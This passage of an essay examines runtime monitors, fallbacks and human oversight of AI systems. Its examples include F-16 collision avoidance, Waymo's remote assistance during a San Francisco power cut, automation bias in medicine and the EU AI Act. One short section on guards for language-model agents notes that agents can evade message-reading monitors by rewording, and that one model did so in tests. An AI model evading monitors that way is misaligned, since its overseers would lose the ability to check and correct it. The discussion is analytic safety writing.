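Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the fallback during operation, so engineers don't have to verify it in advance. The monitor allows a command only if a complete plan for reaching safety afterwards passes a check in simulation. If no new plan passes, the machine follows the last one that did. Even a neural network can propose the plans, because the monitor rejects the bad ones. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the method is safe. In one case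 study, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands but still prevented collisions between modelled F-16 fighter jets.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Some F-16s have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) that can override the pilot. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now. If that path comes too close to the ground on a stored terrain map, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

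Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out warnings, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

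The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and neither gives a date for its count. They also don't report how many hours the aircraft flew or how often the system failed, so these figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions is not a measured rate of success in service. The potential benefit is still large, because flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

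The 2016 case shows that a fallback does not have to be human, since the pilot was unconscious and the person watching could only talk. The system's authority is limited, however. Its designers put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off, and it does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling.

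Designers ranked collision prevention last because pilots would not keep a system that often interfered. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should wait until 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still recover the aircraft, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

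Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a monitor for a city car. Mountains don't move, surveyors can map them beforehand, and one manoeuvre is nearly always the right response.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A car's monitor may depend on a neural network to find obstacles, and that network may fail on images unlike those it was trained on. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise such images so that the car can slow down or stop. A typical detector scores each image, for example by measuring how far the network's internal representation of it is from those of the nearest training images. If the score is above a threshold, it raises an alarm.

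Suppose that 100 of every million images are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of familiar images. Per million images, it misses 5 unfamiliar ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms. With a higher threshold, it might raise only 100 false alarms but miss 40 unfamiliar images. The right balance depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, where false alarms must be very rare, with lift doors, where missing a person in the doorway is much worse than reopening the doors unnecessarily.

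Engineers can control false alarms fairly well. Conformal prediction, which guarantees how often a set of answers includes the right one, can also set an alarm threshold that familiar inputs exceed at most 1 per cent of the time on average. It cannot limit missed detections in the same way, because that would require a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs.

In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not, in general, learnable from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough of these examples, comes arbitrarily close to the best detector available, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

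Suppose, for example, that 10 per cent of familiar images are grey and that half of all images in use will be unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar images are all grey, the best detector rejects every grey image and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If they are all bright green, and no familiar image is, the best detector accepts grey images, rejects green ones and is never wrong. A detector that accepts grey images will be wrong 50 per cent of the time in the first case, and one that rejects them will be wrong at least 5 per cent of the time in the second. The training data contain no unfamiliar images, so they are identical in both cases, and collecting more would not show which detector to use.

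Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never look alike, because a network of fixed size may be unable to draw a tight enough boundary around the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues proved that ordinary networks can learn detection in this case if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough, but not if the number is infinite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that the result offers little practical reassurance.

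*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) also considers the case where there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar inputs. Detection is then learnable exactly when a single detector can be nearly the best both for the familiar inputs and for every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. A camera above a conveyor belt that carries one product may come close to meeting this condition, because anything else on the belt looks different. The paper also notes that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

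Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, turn several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition so that the number of examples needed can depend on the distribution, instead of requiring one number that is enough for all distributions. This may help explain why detectors work reasonably well in practice. But an engineer who doesn't know the distribution still can't tell how many examples are enough.

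Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some dangerous mistakes, because a system can also fail in familiar conditions, as Waymo's cars did around school buses. Out-of-distribution detection can make a system safer, but it cannot replace the proof that the monitor always acts in time.

### When there is nowhere safe to stop

The braking car can reach a safe state by stopping, but an aeroplane in flight has no safe state that simple. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aeroplane's fallback could fly it in circles at a safe height, and that a spacecraft's could put it into a safe orbit. Because the aeroplane can circle only until it runs out of fuel, its fallback must eventually land it.

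Stopping can be dangerous for a car too. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in a fast motorway lane avoids the obstacle ahead but may cause another collision. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports of driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency services in San Francisco. R must exclude states in which stopping creates such hazards, so the fallback must be able to drive the car somewhere safer, which can require much of the perception that engineers were trying not to rely on.

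Fallbacks can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, one fallback may pull up while the other turns back. Engineers can rank the dangers so that the system responds to the most urgent first, which may mean leaving the permitted airspace. They can instead design one fallback for both dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this takes considerably more time and money.

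### Failures that disable both the controller and the fallback

A monitor gives little protection against a fault that affects both it and the AI. If a car's perception system misses a pedestrian, a monitor that uses that system's list of objects will calculate that the road is clear. The car could then hit the pedestrian even if the monitor calculates correctly from that list.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never determined where she was going. A monitor that relied on predicted paths would have had no basis for braking. A cruder monitor that braked for any object ahead might have stopped the car, but it would also brake unnecessarily for harmless objects such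 as cardboard boxes.

Separate sensors help only if they work in the conditions that make the fallback necessary. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) describes a fatal F-16 crash in Michigan in December 2020. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, but it had a function that warned of approaching ground. This function used a radar altimeter on the underside of the aircraft, which could not measure height while the aircraft was steeply banked and diving. According to the investigators, the pilot would therefore have received no warning from this function.

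Shared power can be as dangerous as shared sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off in 2023. Within 30 seconds, both its inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS had failed. The U.S. Air Force found that the main horizon indicator kept moving but gave wrong readings, with no sign that it had failed. Software can have the same weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and fallback run correctly in every control cycle, and a fault in the operating system can crash either of them.

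### The dependability argument

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust learned components as little as possible because these components are hard to understand. In what they call the dependability perspective, the safety of the whole system depends on simpler components, or guards, that engineers can assure by conventional methods. The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, seeks assurance about the AI itself.

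The argument is strongest when a guard can measure what matters without AI. For example, a conventional navigation system can detect when an unmanned aircraft is about to leave its permitted airspace, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Designers can also change the task to make a guard possible. Running a driverless shuttle on its own track, for instance, removes the need to recognise the pedestrians and other traffic it would meet on a public road.

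For cars on public roads, Bloomfield and Rushby propose several layers of protection, like those in a nuclear power station. In the station, an operational system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a separate shutdown system provides the final assurance. A car could similarly have an AI driver, a second AI system that looks for danger, and a conventional emergency brake. The second AI system would not provide strong assurance, but by changing lanes early it could make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. Only the brake would need strong assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, however, that forward collisions are not the only hazard and that braking is not always the right response.

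### Guards for language-model agents

Some tasks for language-model agents suit this approach well. For example, an agent editing a company's customer database can work on a copy, and a verified program can check the changes before they reach the original. If the check fails, the fallback deletes the copy. The original stays intact whatever the agent does to the copy, so nobody has to prove anything about the agent, provided that the agent has no other route to the original and the check covers every kind of damage that matters to the company.

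Payments are nearly as simple. A guard can allow only approved recipients and limit each payment to £100. It also has to keep a running total, because otherwise the agent could make 50 payments of £99.

Emails are harder to guard because nobody can reliably take them back. A guard can check the address against a list, but no simple rule can determine whether the text reveals a trade secret. Advice is even harder to guard because its safety can depend on the person receiving it. "Stop taking the tablets" may be right for one patient and fatal for another, so a guard would need medical knowledge and the patient's history, which would make it about as hard to verify as the chatbot. Refusing to answer is not always a safe fallback, since someone who asks about an overdose may need help immediately.

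Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general-purpose guards cannot assure general-purpose language models. For instance, a guard checking a request to rewrite an essay may be unable to tell whether the user is improving their English or hiding plagiarism. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers make it easy to add guards for particular applications.

In 2024, they thought that language models mostly lacked any model of the world and would therefore fail frequently, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's proofs for 239 programs. The argument about guards doesn't depend on that opinion, though. A more capable model could make a better guard, but engineers would still have no proof that it recognises every harmful message. The conversation may also lack the information needed to tell whether a message is harmful.

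*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists runtime assurance and interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents, and notes that the practices and evidence behind the ten vary considerably in maturity. A copied database and a language model acting as a guard could both count as runtime assurance for an agent, but only the copied database allows a proof like the one for the braking car.

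An agent can also evade a guard that reads its messages by changing how it words them. The AI driver cannot evade the braking monitor this way, because wording does not change the braking distance. Newer agents can be better at evading monitors, as GPT-6.2 Astra was in some tests. A low miss rate in tests with one agent may therefore not hold for the next, so developers have to test the guard again whenever they replace the agent.

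## When safe operation depends on a human overseer

Where nobody can write a rule for a guard to check, developers often ask a person to oversee the system instead. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. No guarantee covers every condition the system may meet.
2. People handle some of the uncovered conditions better than the system does.
3. No machine fallback handles those conditions as well as people do.

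If all three are true, the system seems to need human oversight to reach the required level of safety.

The first premise is true of almost every AI system that works outside a closed setting, but a system can be safe enough in conditions that no guarantee covers. Lifts don't need attendants, for example, even though nobody has proved that a lift will behave correctly in every condition.

There is some good evidence that human overseers can sometimes catch a system's errors. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. Software gave them a risk score for each report, but a fault made some scores wrong. The staff followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, probably because they had other information about the families.

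The third premise can stop being true from one year to the next. Automatic ground collision avoidance has already saved an F-16 whose pilot was unconscious, so in that emergency a machine was the better fallback.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, because an overseer who handles some conditions better than the system may handle others worse, and may intervene in those too.

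### When an overseer causes more failures than they prevent

Suppose a system fails in 10 of every 100,000 cases. An overseer catches 90 per cent of these failures, leaving 1, but wrongly overrides the system in 5 cases it would have handled correctly. The overseer therefore reduces total failures from 10 to 6. Engineers then improve the system until it fails only once in 100,000 cases. The same overseer now leaves 0.1 failures but still adds 5, which raises the total from 1 to 5.1.

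In general:

total failures = f(1 − c) + w

Here f is the number of failures without an overseer, c is the share of those failures the overseer catches, and w is the number of failures the overseer causes. The overseer helps only if fc is greater than w. In the example, the break-even value of f is 5/0.9, or about 5.6 failures per 100,000 cases.

A less accurate system leaves an overseer much more room for mistakes. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by researchers who study oversight, describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right about 90 per cent of patients, so it is wrong about 100 in every 1,000. A doctor who corrects half of these errors improves the results only if they spoil fewer than 50 of the 900 correct diagnoses, or about one in 18. With the system that fails once in 100,000 cases, an overseer who catches 90 per cent of failures improves the results only if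 they wrongly override it less than once in 110,000 cases.

These calculations treat all failures as equally bad. Suppose instead that each system failure kills someone, a wrong override only delays a car, and a death counts as much as 1,000 delays. If the system fails once in 100,000 cases, the overseer reduces the harm in those cases from the equivalent of 1,000 delays to 105. An overseer can therefore be worth having even if they increase the number of failures, as long as their own mistakes are minor.

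The example also assumes that the overseer still catches 90 per cent of failures after the system improves. That is optimistic, because people tend to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails.

### Kinds of oversight

The catch rate and the number of wrong overrides depend on when the person acts and what prompts them to.

| Kind of oversight | When the person acts | Example | What the person can miss or fail to prevent |
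|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before each action | A clerk confirms every payment that an AI agent proposes | A bad payment among hundreds of good ones |
| Live supervision | While the system runs | A driver watches an assistance system steer | A failure too fast for a person to correct |
| Remote assistance | When the system requests help | An assistant answers a driverless taxi's question about a junction | A mistake in a case where the system did not request help |
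| Later review | After the decision | An official reconsiders a refused benefit claim | Harm that nobody can undo |
| Power to shut down | When the whole system has to stop | A company suspends its taxi service | Harm before the stop, or harm from stopping |

Many writers use broader labels for human oversight. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) distinguish a human "in the loop", who guides or corrects the system's outputs as it works, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and intervenes when necessary. A human "in command" keeps ultimate authority over the system. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend a human on the loop for low-risk systems, such as software that processes reports of minor side effects in clinical trials and refers the ones it cannot handle to a person.

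That example is closer to remote assistance than to supervision. The difference matters for safety because a supervisor watching a system can notice a mistake it has not flagged, whereas a remote assistant sees only the questions it sends. However, one person can answer questions from many systems but can closely watch only a few.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

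- **Causal power:** they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives them none.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what would happen if they intervened.
- **Self-control:** they can choose a course of action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or so bored that their mind wanders, may be unable to.
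- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk and give proper weight to other people's interests.

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. So a company that gives an employee a screen but no power to intervene cannot fairly hold that employee responsible for an accident. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this view. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less well informed, and felt they had contributed less to a drone crash, than those with one. The result concerns how responsible people feel, so it is not evidence that giving them a choice prevents crashes.

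The school bus incident in Austin in January 2026 shows how an overseer can have causal power without enough knowledge. Waymo's remote assistant wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals, and the car then drove on. According to the NTSB, four other vehicles had passed the bus by then. They may have made it look as though nobody had to stop, but the investigators have not yet determined the cause.

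Working conditions affect human oversight. Sterz and colleagues point out that people may avoid overriding a system if they have to file a report each time. A recruiter's duty to find the best candidates may conflict with the duty to prevent unfairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds advice from research on job design, such as making overseers feel that their contribution matters.

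The four conditions make a good checklist, but they can't show in advance that an overseer will improve safety. An overseer needs "sufficient" knowledge, and we find out whether they have it by measuring how well they perform. Sterz and colleagues say they left such terms vague on purpose because different jobs require different amounts of knowledge and power. Even an overseer who meets all four conditions can make more mistakes than they correct.

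### Watching a machine that is usually right

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. The operators lose their skills through lack of practice, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a system effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

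Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

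| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the overseer in the first example caught only 45.5 per cent of failures, the overseer would raise the number of failures from 10 to about 10.5. This is only an illustration, because the radiologists were choosing a category on a standard scale, and a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer. The researchers also made 30 per cent of the later suggestions wrong. If a tool were rarely wrong, radiologists might trust it more and catch an even smaller share of its errors.

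Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases and advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who received only correct advice scored about 85 per cent, and those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored about 73 per cent. This comparison doesn't show whether the second group would have done better with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved unaided, while correct advice helped a great deal. The same review reports that explanations of the AI's output do not consistently help, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

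Doctors don't always defer to a machine in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. The researchers tested whether an algorithm could tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The algorithm did little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial did not measure how often doctors would catch one.

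People can also trust a machine too little. In a 2024 trial with 50 American doctors, those with access to a language model scored a median of 76 per cent on written cases, against 74 per cent for those without it. But the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of this kind have used written cases or structured tasks. A doctor who is still questioning a patient may use advice differently.

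The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Current systems are much stronger than the ones in those experiments, so the averages are weak evidence about them. The pattern is still a reason to doubt that people will improve the decisions of an AI that is better than they are.

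### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

A better division of work can avoid some of these problems. The MASAI trial in Sweden, led by Kristina Lång, assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each mammogram, or two if its score was among the highest.

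In results from 2025, screening with AI found 338 cancers, against 262 with standard screening, in groups of almost equal size. It also reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. About 1.5 per cent of women in the AI group had a false alarm, compared with 1.4 per cent in the standard group.

Finding more cancers is not always an improvement, since some might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was worse, and it found no sign of that.

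A second human reader, then, was not functionally required for most of these mammograms. The trial cannot show whether the first reader was required, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. To find out, researchers would have to compare the AI working alone with the AI working alongside a radiologist, on similar patients.

Sterz and colleagues describe other ways to divide the work. People can form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, so that it doesn't influence their first judgement. Engineers can also use conformal prediction to produce a set of possible answers. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set.

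### The second pilot

Aviation has long used one person to check another. Large airliners in Europe must have two pilots, who monitor the aircraft and each other. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone with the autopilot on. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether this would be as safe as current practice.

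*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on earlier research, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep. The other, in an A350 simulator, examined routine flying and emergencies. The plan was for one pilot to fly alone for two to two and a half hours at a time. Current rules allow one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, so the proposal would greatly extend an existing practice.

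The report's main concerns were about what the second pilot does when awake:

- **Noticing that the other pilot is ill.** In a simulation study, a fellow pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were not accurate enough to match a person, especially when a pilot was only partly incapacitated. Software that looks for illogical commands is slow to help during a cruise, when a healthy pilot may give no commands for long periods.
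- **Catching mistakes.** In one simulated medical emergency, a lone pilot initially made an error when choosing an airport for a diversion. The crew corrected it after the second pilot returned to the cockpit.
- **Taking over.** Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. Pilots in the simulator found it hard to wait for a fixed recovery period before helping, particularly if the pilot who had just woken up was the captain.

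Healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between toilet breaks, but the pilot flying alone could not leave the seat for up to two and a half hours.

Some results were more favourable. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting, and grogginess had no measurable effect on performance in the simulator. But few pilots took part in this experiment, so it could easily have missed a difference.

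Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, which is a weaker claim than saying that solo flying is more dangerous. The researchers could not assess some of the new systems the manufacturers intended to use because the manufacturers had not provided details. According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead.

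The study supports the functional argument better than most of the medical evidence does. It identified specific jobs that the second pilot performs, looked for a machine that could do each one, and found none. Its conclusion applies only to current cockpits and to the chosen standard that flying must be as safe as it is today. A reliable way to detect illness would remove one reason for having a second pilot awake, but it would not replace that pilot's checking.

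### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote assistance a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars.

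Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars first detected dark signals at about noon and had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and the assistants fell behind. Some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and the company counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day.

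The delays affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called Waymo for help was still on hold ten minutes later. City dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. The city acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

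Remote assistance for driverless cars can be adequate on a normal day and fail in an emergency. Suppose 70 assistants serve 3,000 cars and take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, they receive only 50 a minute. Then 800 of the cars enter an area where they need help after every four minutes of driving. The other 2,200 cars still send about 37 requests a minute, which leaves capacity for 103 from these 800. Each of the 800 can get an answer only about once every 7.8 minutes, so it drives for four minutes and then stands still for nearly four.

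Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. An industry investigation by the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) found that remote operation practices vary widely between companies.

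More assistants would have shortened the wait, but a company that staffs for its worst day will have most of those staff idle on every other day. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests instead. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, which lets the cars cross dark junctions there with fewer checks. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

This change suggests that Waymo now believes the cars can do without many of the checks. Whether that is right depends on how often an assistant's answer prevented a mistake, and neither the filing nor the company's earlier account includes that number. If the answers almost never prevented one, the checks were making the streets less safe that evening, but if assistants often stopped a car from driving into cross traffic, removing the checks could cause crashes.

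Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems fair, since the cars did what their designers intended. A safety assessment therefore has to cover the assistants, the hotline and the emergency plan as well as the software.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets either, and incident reports peaked afterwards, between 6 and 8 pm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of stopped taxis could block roads after an earthquake. Cars that lose their connection cannot get help from assistants, however many are on duty, so they need to be able to move out of traffic on their own.

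### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European law treats human oversight mainly as a way to reduce risk. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that oversight "aim to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Oversight matters most where risks remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, much as in the functional argument.

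Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. These requirements correspond to the first two conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues, causal power and epistemic access. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

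The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph, like separate teams of programmers, will probably make some of the same mistakes.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. This is sensible, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that even trained people remain susceptible to it. The In-Mind article calls the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve", because it relies on people to reduce risk when there is limited evidence that they can. The article adds that a human presence can make people trust a system more without making it safer.

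Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, had raised a similar objection in 2022, after reviewing 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms appear legitimate. He proposed institutional oversight instead, which would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its staff could oversee it, before putting it into use.

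Green's proposal would deal with the problem in the worked example, because an agency could measure how many failures its overseers catch and how many they cause. Article 14 doesn't require that measurement. It says oversight should be proportionate to the risk, so a very reliable system might need little more than a way to stop it. But a provider could also meet the requirements with an overseer who raises the number of failures from 1 to 5.1. The critics' evidence doesn't show that oversight always fails, though, and people caught many of the wrong scores in Allegheny County.

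No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It says compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the bodies that enforce the rules and assess compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

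## Whether a reliable system would still need human oversight

In a hypothetical case, engineers have proved that a machine makes fewer mistakes than any person in every condition in which it may operate. It makes 1 mistake in 100,000 decisions, while the best people make 10. The world model behind the proof is accurate, and the specification is the one people want.

Under these assumptions, an overseer could still be useful. A person who makes more mistakes than the machine may still catch some of the machine's, just as a second reader of mammograms can spot a cancer that a better reader missed. If we also assume that people who override the machine cause at least as many failures as they prevent, then human oversight is not functionally required, and anyone who still wants it needs an ethical reason.

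### The case for removing the human

Suppose that the machine would make a million decisions a year and get 10 of them wrong, where the best people would get 100 wrong. If each mistake harms one person, keeping people in charge harms 90 more people a year. The case for removing them has three premises:

1. Whoever runs a system that can seriously harm people owes them reasonable care to avoid that harm.
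2. Switching to the machine would prevent nine tenths of the harm and raise nobody's risk.
3. Nothing that people gain from keeping a human in charge is important enough to justify the extra harm.

If all three are true, keeping the human wrongs the 90 people. The words "in every condition" make this stronger than an argument about totals, because nobody can complain that others gain at their expense if the system lowers everyone's risk. A system that is safer only on average may be more dangerous for some group, whose members could make that complaint.

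The roboticist Ronald Arkin applied this reasoning to weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has identified a target, and it feels no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He does not think robots are good enough yet, and has supported a moratorium until they are. The US government similarly argued in 2018 that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

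The law professor Eugene Volokh made the case for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He would evaluate them by their written opinions. If expert readers find a machine's opinions as persuasive as those of human judges, we should accept its rulings, however it arrives at them. We can't inspect a human judge's reasoning either, only the written opinion. A cheap machine judge could also help people who can't afford a long case. Persuasiveness is an imperfect test, since a skilled writer can argue well for the wrong result. The imaginary machine doesn't depend on that test because engineers have proved how rarely it errs.

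Premise 2 is an assumption of the thought experiment, and few people would deny premise 1, so most arguments for keeping human oversight are arguments against premise 3.

### Responsibility for the remaining mistakes

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap":

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
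2. Nobody can do this for a machine that keeps learning from experience.
3. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible for it.

Robert Sparrow extended the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, and he argues that no one can be when a weapon chooses its own targets. The programmers may have warned everyone that the weapon was unpredictable, the officer who sent it out did not choose its targets, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

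But an officer can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. If officers release a weapon that they know will hit the wrong target once in 100,000 strikes, they are responsible for accepting that rate. A proof strengthens this objection, because Matthias's second premise is about machines whose behaviour nobody can predict, and a guarantee is a prediction of how the machine will behave.

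There may still be nobody to blame for a particular AI mistake. Victims and their families can reasonably mind this, but the same is true of other technology. When a well-maintained brake fails because of a hidden crack, there may be nobody to blame, but the manufacturer can still pay compensation, an investigator can find the cause, and a regulator can ground the fleet.

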